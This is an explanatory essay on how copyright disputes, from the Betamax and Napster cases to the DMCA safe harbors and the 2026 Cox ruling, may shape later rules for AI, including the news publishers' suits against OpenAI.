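# How Early Disputes in One Industry Shape Later Rules for AI in General

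## How can one industry's dispute set the rules for others?

The first rules for a new technology often come from disputes in the first industry it disrupts. Film studios sued over the home video recorder, record labels sued over music file sharing, and since 2023 authors, musicians, actors and news publishers have been fighting over what AI companies and studios may do with their work, voices and faces. Each of these is a sectoral dispute, a conflict within one industry over how people may use a new technology there, whether in court, in a legislature or in contract talks. The outcome often affects only that industry, but sometimes it spreads. The best-known example is in online copyright, where a procedure that the US Congress wrote in the 1990s for pirated material later appeared in laws on quite different kinds of content. It is unclear whether the same thing is happening with AI, and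 the question matters more than it did for copyright because people also use AI to steer cars, read medical scans and advise armies on targets.

A series of US copyright rulings shows how a dispute in one industry can set rules for others. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for illegal copying by people who bought its Betamax video recorder, because the machine had substantial lawful uses, a test the Court borrowed from patent law. Lawyers argued over that ruling throughout the file-sharing cases, and in 2005 the Court ruled against Grokster, a software company that had sought out infringing users. In March 2026 it relied on both rulings to find that Cox Communications, an internet provider, was not liable for subscribers who had downloaded music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet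 Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, copyright owners will now find it harder to hold AI companies, among others, liable for what their users do. *Observations on Cox v. Sony* describes how Sony, which won in 1984 as the maker of a copying machine, lost in 2026 as an owner of music.

The most recent case is the litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The publishers argued, among other things, that users infringe copyright when they get ChatGPT to reproduce articles, and that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft knowingly help them. The two companies invoked the 1984 ruling on Sony's video recorder. In *Opinion* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that the ruling did not stop the claim at that early stage. He reasoned that Sony's dealings with a customer ended at the sale, while a chatbot's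 maker goes on dealing with its users, and that the video recorder, unlike ChatGPT, was not built from allegedly copied works.

Daniel Lyons's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* (2026) reads the Supreme Court's later Cox decision as protecting even companies that have a continuing relationship with their customers, which undercuts one of Stein's two distinctions. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for judgment, arguing that the Court had rejected exactly the publishers' theory, according to MLex's *OpenAI say newspapers don't have triable US copyright case* (2026). The New York Times and the Daily News group gave up the theory, and in August Stein dismissed it with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Music publishers suing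 Anthropic, another AI developer, dropped similar claims, and the law firm McKool Smith thinks Cox is the likely reason.

Other plaintiffs' claims have survived Cox, at least for now. A judge allowed film studios to proceed with claims of direct and secondary infringement against the Chinese video-generation company MiniMax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). A claim against the chipmaker Nvidia also survived because the court found it plausible that certain Nvidia scripts had no use except infringement, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI* suggests that, if intent is what counts, book publishers can argue that a machine made to write indistinguishably from an author encourages infringement by design.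 AI companies have thus inherited a test from 1984, but lawyers still disagree about what a company must do to fail it.

### Liability, safe harbors and takedown notices

Direct liability falls on whoever commits the wrong, which in copyright means a person who copies, adapts, performs or distributes a work without permission. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong, and in copyright it has two main forms. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if the defendant doesn't know of the particular act. Courts have applied it to the owners of venues where musicians performed works without permission. Contributory liability applies to a defendant who helps someone else infringe. Since Cox it requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that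 the defendant induced the infringement or tailored its service to it.

The publishers' suits against OpenAI contained both direct and secondary claims. The Times's claim that OpenAI copied its articles to train a model is one of direct infringement, which Cox does not affect. OpenAI's defense there is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying and that courts apply case by case, weighing four factors. The 1984 video recorder ruling is relevant here too, because the Court also found that recording television at home for private viewing was fair use. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites the ruling in its fair use argument. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which supports OpenAI on training, cites it to show that courts must judge each use of a copy separately,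 since private viewing was fair but selling the same recordings might not have been.

A safe harbor is a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) offers several to online services, including one for material that users post. To qualify for that one, a service must run a notice-and-takedown procedure, in which it removes infringing material after the copyright owner reports it. It must also adopt and reasonably apply a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

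Services can choose whether to meet a safe harbor's conditions. One that doesn't loses the protection, and a court then decides whether it is liable under the ordinary rules, which it may not be. Companies therefore have reason to comply only so far as they fear liability without the safe harbor. In Cox, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the provider should win but objected to the breadth of the majority's reasoning. She argued that if internet providers no longer face any realistic prospect of secondary liability, they have little reason to keep meeting the DMCA's conditions. A safe harbor copied into another field will likewise do very little unless companies there face some liability to escape.

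### Rules for one sector, rules for all

A sector-specific rule binds one industry or governs one kind of claim, while a general rule applies to every industry. A rule can be broad in the technologies it covers but narrow in the harms it addresses. The Cox rule, for example, covers internet providers, AI companies and online marketplaces, but only for contributory copyright claims. It would not apply to a patient's lawsuit over an injury caused by a faulty diagnostic program.

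Lyons accepts that limit, which Sotomayor had stressed, but goes further than the Court did. Lyons emphasizes the broader principle that liability should generally rest with the person who does the harm, and that intermediaries should not be liable for uses they never intended, especially where a technology has both good and bad uses. This is a policy preference about all technologies, based on a decision about one kind of lawsuit. Someone with authority would still have to adopt it, perhaps a judge in an injury case or a legislator drafting an AI bill. Rules spread between sectors through such choices. They can also spread when a court words its holding more broadly than the dispute before it, or when a company finds it cheap to use a system built for one kind of complaint to handle others.

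The wording of a rule can also extend it beyond the industry where the dispute began. Actors and singers have fought over digital replicas, realistic computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. According to a U.S. Department of Justice summary, the White House policy framework of March 2026 asks Congress to consider protections against unauthorized replicas for "individuals", a term that also covers people who are not performers.

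### General AI governance and high-stakes AI

General AI governance is the whole body of rules that shape how people build and use AI across industries, whether or not a government makes them. It includes statutes, court rulings, and guidance from regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to makers of medical software. It also includes private contracts, such as those in which some publishers have sold AI developers access to paywalled articles. Company practices are part of it too. For example, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of old news articles, which limits what users can do just as a statute can.

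*Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) argues that American courts are already regulating AI, though no one calls it regulation, because lawsuits determine who may seek redress and which injuries count as AI harms. The essay credits litigation with setting agendas and revealing facts about private systems. It also warns that judges may generalize too far from the facts of a particular case, and that the lawsuits may come from too few places and too few kinds of litigant. Both warnings are relevant to AI law because newspapers, novelists and record companies have done so much to start it.

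High-stakes AI is AI whose failure or misuse could kill people or do large-scale damage. Examples include systems that control driverless cars and software that recommends drug doses. The Justice Department's filing quotes a 2022 list of military uses from the US Government Accountability Office, including drones and advice on where to aim missiles. The most capable general models also qualify, since a malicious user could use some of their abilities to cause mass harm. A program that imitates a singer usually does not qualify, although it may deprive the singer of a living.

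Systems are hard to sort this way because one model can fall on both sides. OpenAI told the court that it had set out to build "generalist" models that could switch between many tasks, and that it had gathered training text from all over the internet for that purpose. A ruling that forbade such training without a license would therefore reach well beyond newspapers. It would change what a hospital pays for a model and perhaps how good the model is. But it would not set medicine's rules, such as how the hospital should test the model before using it on patients or who should pay if a patient died.

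Concerns about high-stakes AI can also influence a dispute in one industry. In the OpenAI litigation, government lawyers told the court that legal rules which make it significantly harder to build an American AI industry threaten national security. They were arguing for one side of the fair use question, but their argument brought concerns about drones and missiles into a copyright dispute over newspaper articles.

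### The claim and two tests for it

The claim that creative-industry disputes are setting the rules for AI has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, disputes over songs, novels and news will determine how judges and lawmakers treat high-stakes AI, including who is responsible when a system injures people, what proof is required, and what a company can do to protect itself. Judges and lawmakers will find it too hard to choose different answers. In the weak form, the disputes supply vocabulary and tools, such as safe harbors, notices, licenses and tests of intent, which later rule-makers may or may not reuse.

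The strong form is a good hypothesis partly because it is easy to test. It would be wrong if the rules for medical AI or self-driving cars turn out to come from older medical and vehicle law, or if they come from copyright but lawmakers can drop them without much trouble. The weak form is much harder to refute because lawyers constantly reuse old vocabulary, so the important question is how much difference the reuse made.

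Any example can be examined by asking whether the later rule descended from the earlier one and whether it is hard to change. Cox clearly meets the first test, because the Court named its two earlier rulings and refused to recognize any contributory liability beyond them. Whether the rule is hard to change is less clear. Judges created contributory liability in copyright, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could write its own standard into the Copyright Act, as it has done for patents. However, Ben Anderson argued in a New York University law journal before Cox that the existing rule on secondary liability favored heavily capitalized AI developers. Such companies have an interest in keeping the law favorable to them and can afford to defend it.

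A rule's age is a poor guide to whether it is locked in. In 1971, a federal appeals court in New York stated the broader test, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough. Lower courts relied on it for more than half a century, until the Supreme Court ended it with one decision. A rule is locked in when it persists because abandoning it has become difficult, even if a better one is available. A rule can also last because nobody has yet had a reason to attack it. Theories of path dependence, the process by which early steps make later options easier or harder, or more or less likely, try to explain how the difficulty of abandoning a rule builds up.

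It is hard to prove that one rule came from another, because similar rules can arise separately or share a source. As Stein noted in the 2025 opinion, the old copyright test came from a general common-law doctrine that anyone who knowingly furthers a wrong shares liability for it. Suppose a legislature now made AI developers liable for knowingly helping a user build a weapon. The statute would closely resemble the old copyright test, but it might have come directly from the common law. The same problem arises with company practice. One chatbot may refuse to reprint a newspaper article and another may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but that similarity is not evidence that one refusal led to the other.

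Advocates also have reasons to play resemblances up or down. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) quotes Microsoft's lawyers as writing that copyright law was no more an obstacle to the language model than it had been to the video recorder. The Times replied that Sony would have lost if it had built its recorders out of films to make competing films, according to The Decoder's *New York Times fights back against Microsoft's weird VCR comparisons* (2024). Both sides were arguing about whether a rule should carry over. Showing that one did carry over requires different evidence: a citation in the later ruling, wording that a drafter copied, or testimony from the later rule's writers about where they got it.

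## Where did safe harbors and notice-and-takedown come from?

Congress wrote the DMCA's safe harbors in response to disputes over bulletin board systems, which subscribers dialed into by modem to swap messages and files, and over the first companies to sell access to the internet. People often describe the safe harbors as a response to Napster, the program that let music fans copy songs from one another's computers, but President Bill Clinton signed the law in October 1998 and Napster launched in 1999. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had worked on the law, said in 2002 that "none of us were thinking beyond Web sites", according to *Twenty Years of the DMCA* (2018), a history from the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group.

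### The bulletin board cases

Almost anyone could run an online bulletin board. *Intellectual Property and the NII* (1995), a US government report known as the White Paper, said that starting one cost under $2,000 and that there were more than 60,000 operators. Many had little idea what their subscribers were uploading, and the Copyright Act did not make clear whether that affected their liability for infringement.

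George Frena ran a small bulletin board in Florida, where subscribers had uploaded photographs from *Playboy*. Someone had replaced the magazine's trademark on some of them with the board's name and telephone number. Frena said that he had not uploaded the pictures, had not known about them until he was sued, and had then deleted them. In *Playboy Enterprises, Inc. v. Frena* (1993), Judge Schlesinger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled for Playboy without a trial. According to Samson's summary of the case, the judge reasoned that copyright infringement does not require intent or knowledge, so an innocent infringer is still liable and innocence affects only the size of the damages. The usual range at the time was $500 to $20,000 for each work, although a court could go as low as $200 for an innocent infringer.

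Chad Scherman, who ran a board called MAPHIA from a home in San Francisco, had a much weaker excuse. About 400 users traded copies of Sega's video games on the board, and Scherman sold a $350 device for copying game cartridges, with free downloads for buyers. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Maphia* (1994), Judge Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found evidence that Scherman knew about the copying and had solicited it. She issued a preliminary injunction, holding that Sega would probably prove both direct and contributory infringement. Providing the facilities and encouraging the copying was enough, even though Scherman might not know exactly when a user uploaded or downloaded a game. The court later made the injunction permanent.

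The most influential ruling came out of a dispute between Scientology and Dennis Erlich, a former minister who had become a critic of the church. Erlich posted passages by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to a forum on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. His posts went through a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 subscribers, then through Netcom, one of the largest internet access companies in the United States. Two organizations that owned the copyrights asked Klemesrud and Netcom to cut off Erlich's access. Klemesrud asked them to prove their ownership, and they refused. Netcom replied that it could not screen posts in advance and that cutting off Erlich would mean cutting off everyone on Klemesrud's board.

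In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc.* (1995), Judge Whyte, of the same California court as Wilken, rejected the claim of direct infringement. Netcom's computers automatically copied whatever subscribers sent. Whyte compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it, and held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation". Otherwise every computer that had relayed Erlich's messages around the world would have infringed too. Whyte also doubted that Frena should have been directly liable for what subscribers posted.

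The contributory infringement claim survived, but only for the period after the copyright owners complained. Netcom kept posts for eleven days, so it may still have had time to delete some of them when the letter arrived, and it admitted that it had not looked at them. But Whyte limited liability to cases where the operator could reasonably verify the complaint. If it could not, perhaps because the use may be fair or the complainant has not supplied the necessary documents, its lack of knowledge is reasonable and it is not liable.

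The vicarious liability claim failed because Netcom charged a fixed fee and nothing showed that it profited from Erlich's posts, though it had suspended accounts more than a thousand times, which suggested that it could control its subscribers. Netcom and Klemesrud later settled, so no jury decided whether Netcom should have removed the posts.

None of these decisions bound courts elsewhere. A court that followed the Frena ruling might hold an operator liable as soon as a subscriber uploaded a file, while one that followed Netcom might do so only if the operator ignored a credible complaint. Online services therefore had good reason to want a clear rule from Congress, preferably one closer to Netcom.

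### The White Paper and the bargain

The Clinton administration did not want to give online service providers a safe harbor. In September 1995, two months before the Netcom ruling, Commerce Secretary Ron Brown and Patent Commissioner Bruce Lehman presented the White Paper, written by a federal task force on the "national information infrastructure." It had no strict legal standing, as Washington Technology's *White Paper Creeps into Case Law* (1996) noted, but it set out the administration's position.

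Some people wanted to exempt online services from copyright liability, or to hold them liable only if they knew of an infringement and could stop it. The White Paper called any reduction in liability premature at best. It accepted that a large service could not review every message, but noted that copyright law held photo finishers strictly liable even though they could not inspect every roll of film. It argued that a service was in a better position than the copyright owner to prevent infringement, even if both were fairly innocent, because the service knew its subscribers, charged them and could disconnect them. It also warned that an exemption would reward providers for refusing to look for infringement, and would discourage the growth of insurance, licensing and technical protections.

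It also argued that the industry had been growing quickly under the existing rules. This was weak evidence that liability did no harm, because the Frena ruling was less than two years old and many operators may not yet have understood their risk.

The working group conceded some points that later became important. It accepted that a company supplying only the wires, as a telephone company does, would have a good argument for an exemption, and that a single rule might not suit every service. It also said providers should have an incentive to react promptly when a copyright owner notified them of infringing material, and it urged providers, copyright owners and the government to negotiate.

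Two bills based on the White Paper's draft legislation went to Congress in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Proposals for the National Information Infrastructure* (1995) discussed provider liability under "other" issues, after the bills' main provisions. The law professor Pamela Samuelson attacked the administration's plan in her *Wired* article *The Copyright Grab*, saying it would force online services to snoop through their customers' files. Litman's *Responses to Questions for the Record* recounts that libraries, telecommunications companies, makers of computers and consumer electronics, consumer organizations and civil liberties groups also objected.

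Trade associations then negotiated, with representatives from film studios, book and software publishers, record labels, online services, telephone companies and broadcasters. On provider liability, copyright owners wanted online services to help them find and block infringing material. Telecommunications companies said they could not tell whether a file infringed or whether the person who posted it had permission. Members of Congress encouraged the two groups to find a solution, and Representative Bob Goodlatte led negotiating sessions, according to Litman's Senate testimony. In September 1997 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on a separate bill to limit providers' liability.

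Ordinary users were not one of the two sides that Congress asked to reach a deal, although the deal would decide what happened to their posts. Asp (2017), in *Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, argues that the law left the average consumer behind, and traces the habit of negotiating copyright law among interested industries back to 1909. Film companies were absent from the preliminary talks that year, and they needed Congress to amend the law in 1912 after a publisher successfully sued over a film of *Ben Hur*. The companies that would later receive the most takedown notices were absent from the talks in the 1990s because most of them did not yet exist. YouTube, for example, dates from 2005.

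Both sides had reasons to settle. Online services wanted to know what they had to do to avoid damages, and copyright owners wanted material removed faster than a court could order it. Copyright owners also wanted the rest of the DMCA, which gave legal protection to the digital locks on their works and implemented two international treaties. This probably made them more willing to compromise on the liability of online services.

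*The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22* (Schultz, 2020) reports that Representative Howard Coble, introducing a provider-liability bill in the House in 1998, said that it "essentially codifie[d]" the Netcom result. Ginsburg (1999), a copyright scholar, thought that the enacted provider rules codified the case law only in part. Ginsburg's description is more accurate. Congress kept Whyte's idea that a complaint changes a provider's position, but it added a detailed complaint procedure that dealt with doubtful cases quite differently.

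### How Section 512 works

Section 512 of U.S. copyright law creates safe harbors for four kinds of service. The first covers simply carrying material from one place to another, as Netcom did. The second covers caching, which means keeping temporary copies so that popular pages load faster. The third covers hosting material for users, and the fourth covers search engines, directories and links. If a company offers several of these services, a court judges each under its own conditions.

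To qualify for any of the four safe harbors, a company must have a repeat-infringer policy, tell its subscribers about it, and not interfere with standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. A company that qualifies owes no money damages, but a court can still order it to close an account or block access to particular material.

Hosts face further conditions. A host must not actually know that particular material infringes, or have "red flag" knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that make the infringement apparent. If it gains either kind of knowledge, or receives a valid notice, it must remove the material "expeditiously", a word the statute does not define. It must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control, a condition that closely follows the old test for vicarious liability. It must also name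 an agent to receive complaints and give the agent's contact details on its website and to the Copyright Office.

However, Section 512 does not require a host to monitor its service or actively look for suspicious facts to keep its protection. This is in some tension with the red flag condition, since a host that never looks will see few red flags. Schultz, who chaired an advisory board of the Copyright Alliance, complains that courts have since made the problem worse by requiring knowledge of specific infringing items, which lets a host ignore obvious signs of piracy in general.

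An invented case shows the whole procedure. Suppose that Maya, a photographer, finds one of her pictures on Tom's travel blog. On Monday, March 1, she sends a notice to the agent of the company that hosts the blog. The notice must contain:

- her signature, physical or electronic;
- the name or description of her photograph;
- the location of the copy that she wants the host to remove;
- her contact details;
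- a statement that she believes in good faith that neither the copyright owner nor the law has authorized the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that she has authority to act for the copyright owner.

The perjury clause covers only Maya's authority to act. If she owns the picture but is wrong about Tom's right to use it, she has not committed perjury.

If Maya leaves out something essential, such as the location of the copy, a court won't treat the notice as evidence that the host knew about the infringement. If she identifies her photograph, the copy and herself but forgets one of the formal statements, the host must try to contact her or otherwise help her fix the notice before it can use the omission in its defense. The host does not have to investigate whether her claim is right.

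The host removes the picture on March 2 and promptly tells Tom. Section 512 protects the host from a lawsuit by Tom over a good-faith removal, even if a court later finds no infringement. If Tom does nothing, the picture stays offline and no judge considers the dispute. Maya can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the host to identify Tom, in case she wants to sue him.

But Tom believes he bought a license from a picture agency, so he sends a counter-notice. In it he identifies the picture and where it appeared, and states under penalty of perjury that he believes in good faith that the host removed it because of a mistake or misidentification. He must also sign it, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, agree to accept legal papers from Maya, and give his name, address and telephone number, so an anonymous blogger would have to give up anonymity to send one.

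The host receives the counter-notice on Monday, March 8, and forwards a copy to Maya. It must restore the picture 10 to 14 business days later, between March 22 and March 26. Maya can prevent this by suing Tom for a court order to stop the infringement and telling the host's agent that she has done so. If she does not, the picture returns after about three weeks offline, and the host is not liable to Maya for restoring it on schedule. If the host refuses to restore it, it loses only its protection from a claim by Tom, and the terms of his account may leave him without a claim.

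Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a notice that material infringes, or in a counter-notice that its removal was a mistake, may have to pay the other side's damages, including legal fees. If Maya had forgotten about the agency's license, the penalty would not apply to her.

Under Whyte's reasoning in Netcom, if Tom had a plausible claim of fair use, the host could reasonably have left his picture up while it was unsure whether the picture infringed. Under Section 512 the host can still leave it up, but it then loses the safe harbor, so removing the picture is safer. Congress spared hosts from judging copyright claims, but it also made removal the normal response to a complaint, whether or not the complaint was sound.

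This trade was more reasonable for the internet of 1998 than it may now seem. Schultz estimates that a song took more than ten minutes to download over a home telephone line and a film took more than a day, so a copyright owner who acted quickly could hope to limit a file's spread. He describes the procedure as a way to hold things steady until the owner could take the uploader to court.

### Section 230 and the libel suits

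Online services were also facing defamation lawsuits. A bookstore or library that distributes a libelous book is generally liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel, while the book's publisher has greater responsibility. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor and held that it was not liable for a libel it had no reason to know about. The White Paper contrasted the case with copyright law, under which direct infringers are liable regardless of what they know.

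In 1995 a New York state court reached the opposite result in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy. An anonymous user of Prodigy, another online service, had accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and had content guidelines, screening software and volunteers who could delete posts. The judge concluded that this control made Prodigy a publisher. As a result, a service that tried to remove offensive material could face more liability than one that let everything through.

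Congress reversed that result within a year. Section 230, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, bars treating online services as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the provision, wanted companies to be able to moderate without being punished for it. Section 230 has no notices, counter-notices or removal deadlines. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service was not liable for a defamatory post even after the victim reported it.

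Suppose Maya complains about a post in which Tom falsely calls her a thief. She can sue Tom, but she has no claim against the host for ignoring her letter and leaving the post up. If the post also contains her photograph, the host has a strong reason to remove the photograph but no legal reason to remove the accusation.

On a course page titled *Safe Harbors and Chilling Effects*, the law professor Wendy Seltzer asked students why copyright and defamation might be treated differently. One reason is probably that copyright law already held direct infringers strictly liable, so online services had more to bargain over. Another may be that film studios and record labels had trade associations that could negotiate with the telephone companies for years, while people who sue for libel rarely have much in common.

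The two laws also differed in scope. Section 230 grew out of libel disputes, but Congress worded it to cover many kinds of claims over users' posts, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property. Because of the intellectual property exception, online services still needed a separate settlement with copyright owners in 1998. Section 512 applies only to copyright, so its procedure could spread to other kinds of content only if lawmakers or companies copied it.

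## What did the music file-sharing cases settle, and did it last?

Section 512's takedown procedure works when a company stores the infringing file and can delete it. Napster's users kept songs on their own computers, and its servers held only an index of file names. When a user searched for a song, a server returned a list of matches from the index. It then found the internet address of a computer that had the file, and that computer sent the song directly to the user, according to court findings reprinted in a casebook (Duke Law, 2014). If Napster deleted a name from the index, the user who had listed the song still had it and could rename the file and list it again.

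Internet access providers had even less to remove. If Tom had shared a song from his laptop instead of posting Maya's photograph on a blog, his provider would only have carried the data. The copying would have been over by the time a complaint arrived, as law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Congress therefore did not apply notice-and-takedown to access providers. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that record labels could not even use Section 512's quick subpoena to make Verizon name its subscribers, because it applies only to services that store material.

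Judges decided the file-sharing cases mostly under secondary liability rules that earlier judges had developed in cases about films, concerts and video recorders.

### From the video recorder to Grokster

The Supreme Court first dealt with contributory infringement in the *Ben Hur* case of 1911. The film company, Kalem, sold its film to distributors and did not run theaters itself. Public showings of the film infringed, and the Court held Kalem liable because it had advertised the film for that use. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes noted, drawing on cases about liquor sellers, that a seller who knew of a buyer's unlawful plans but was indifferent to them might not be liable.

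In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Universal and Disney argued that Sony was responsible when viewers taped their programs on its Betamax recorder. Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion borrowed a test from patent law, which asks whether a product has substantial lawful uses. Ochoa points out that the opinion worded this test in three ways in three consecutive sentences. The first required the product to be widely used for legitimate purposes, the second required it merely to be capable of substantial noninfringing uses, and the third required it to be capable of commercially significant ones.

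Sony met the test. The major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers did not object to home taping, and taping without permission also counted as a lawful use because it was fair use. The justices had first voted 5 to 4 against Sony, but it won by the same margin after Justice Sandra Day O'Connor changed sides.

Napster relied on the Sony ruling, since people could also use its program to share music lawfully. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that it could not infer guilty knowledge from the program's design alone. But Napster also ran the index, and the record industry had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files. The court applied the test from the Netcom case about Dennis Erlich's Usenet posts, under which an operator is contributorily liable if it learns of specific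 infringing material on its system and fails to remove it.

The judges also found vicarious liability likely, relying on a case about a flea market whose operator had let vendors sell pirated recordings. Napster could block users, just as the flea market's operator could evict vendors, and the free music attracted the users Napster's future revenue depended on.

The Ninth Circuit then narrowed the trial judge's injunction. The labels had to tell Napster which songs and files to block, and Napster had to block them and police its index as far as it could. This arrangement closely resembled notice-and-takedown, although the court had left Napster's eligibility for a safe harbor to be decided at a trial that never took place. Napster could not comply with the modified injunction and shut down.

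Aimster's users swapped files through instant-messaging services. The company encrypted the transfers and argued that it therefore could not know what people were copying. In 2003 Judge Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge. Aimster's own tutorial, which used copyrighted songs as examples, also weighed against the company.

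Posner also made the Sony test harder to meet. Aimster had to show that people actually used its service lawfully, not just that they could, and it had produced no evidence that they did. A service with both real lawful uses and substantial infringing ones would still need to show that reducing the infringement would have been disproportionately costly. The court upheld a preliminary injunction that had closed Aimster.

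Posner's opinion looked for "analogies in the law of aiding and abetting", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). His example was a shop that sells dresses to customers it knows are prostitutes. The shop does not become an accomplice by doing so. He thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong to suggest that knowledge of specific infringing uses is always enough for liability. The appeals courts disagreed about whether knowledge is enough more than twenty years before the Supreme Court ruled on the question.

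Grokster and StreamCast, the distributor of Morpheus, tried to avoid Napster's fate by not using a central index. Grokster's software kept the index on some of its users' computers, while Morpheus passed each search from one computer to the next. Once people had the software, neither company could control what they did with it. Applying the Sony test, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies because their software was capable of substantial lawful uses.

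The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2005. It read its 1984 Sony ruling as a limit on what courts may infer from a product's design, and said the ruling did not require them to ignore other evidence of intent. It then took a second rule from patent law, the inducement test. A company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if clear statements or other affirmative steps show that object.

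The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast was strong. They had courted former Napster users, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more from advertising as use of their software grew. The Court cautioned that neither the lack of filters nor knowledge that people were infringing would have been enough by itself to make them liable. Grokster settled and closed, and a trial judge later found StreamCast liable.

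The Court did not decide whether software used overwhelmingly for piracy could still pass the Sony test. Three justices, led by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak, and three others, led by Stephen Breyer, thought it was sufficient. In *"Nice Questions" Unanswered*, Post, Bridy and Sandefur called the result a "deferred verdict" on file sharing.

The inducement test was also fairly easy to avoid, because a developer could refrain from promoting piracy. Much file sharing moved to BitTorrent, a file-transfer method that many programs support and that has plenty of lawful uses. The labels sued thousands of individual file sharers, but infringement was so common that this had little effect.

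### How notices became leverage

The labels then turned to the companies that connected file sharers to the internet. These access providers had no duty to take down songs, but their safe harbor required a repeat-infringer policy. Monitoring companies could detect someone sharing a song, record the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), and send a notice to the provider. The provider could not remove the song, but repeated notices about one connection were evidence that it knew it had a repeat infringer.

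Knowledge mattered because lower courts still applied the 1971 test of knowledge plus material contribution from Gershwin, a case about a company that managed concert artists. Later judges moved the test closer to the conditions of Section 512, as Ochoa describes. In 2007, the Ninth Circuit said that a computer system's operator could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on its system and did not take simple measures to prevent further damage. A host had to do almost the same thing to keep its safe harbor. Judges were increasingly deciding who was liable by using something like the conditions Congress had written to let hosts escape liability.

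The music company BMG used this combination against Cox. Its agent, Rightscorp, sent Cox millions of notices, which Cox deleted without reading because Rightscorp had included settlement demands for subscribers. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, held that Cox had lost the safe harbor because it had not reasonably implemented its repeat-infringer policy. For a time, Cox had closed some subscribers' accounts only to reopen them soon afterwards. The court also held that a subscriber could be a repeat infringer even if no court had found any infringement.

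But the Fourth Circuit threw out BMG's $25 million verdict. The trial judge had told jurors that Cox could be liable if it should have known about the infringement, but the appeals court required actual knowledge or willful blindness. The parties settled.

In the next case, Sony Music and other labels sued Cox over infringement that took place in 2013 and 2014. The BMG ruling had already denied Cox the safe harbor for that period. The labels' monitoring company, MarkMonitor, had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Under its policy, Cox first sent warnings, then suspended accounts, and could close an account after thirteen notices. In those two years it closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement it identified. The labels pointed to Cox employees' messages about protecting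 revenue.

In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement and decided that it had acted willfully. US copyright law lets copyright owners claim statutory damages without proving how much money they lost. The jury awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. The total would have been about $7.5 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work and about $1.5 billion at the willful maximum of $150,000. That wide range gave any provider that had ignored notices a strong reason to settle.

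The Fourth Circuit overturned the vicarious liability finding in 2024 because Cox charged subscribers the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, and so did not profit directly from the infringement. Judge Whyte had used the same reasoning for Netcom in 1995. The labels argued that subscribers with twenty or more notices paid higher fees for extra data, but the judges thought those customers might have wanted it for lawful streaming or video games. They upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew to be repeat infringers, but they threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages before the Supreme Court took the case.

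### What the Supreme Court decided in Cox

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, started from the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for someone else's infringement. He wrote that Congress usually says so when it wants such secondary liability, so the Court was unwilling to extend it beyond its precedents.

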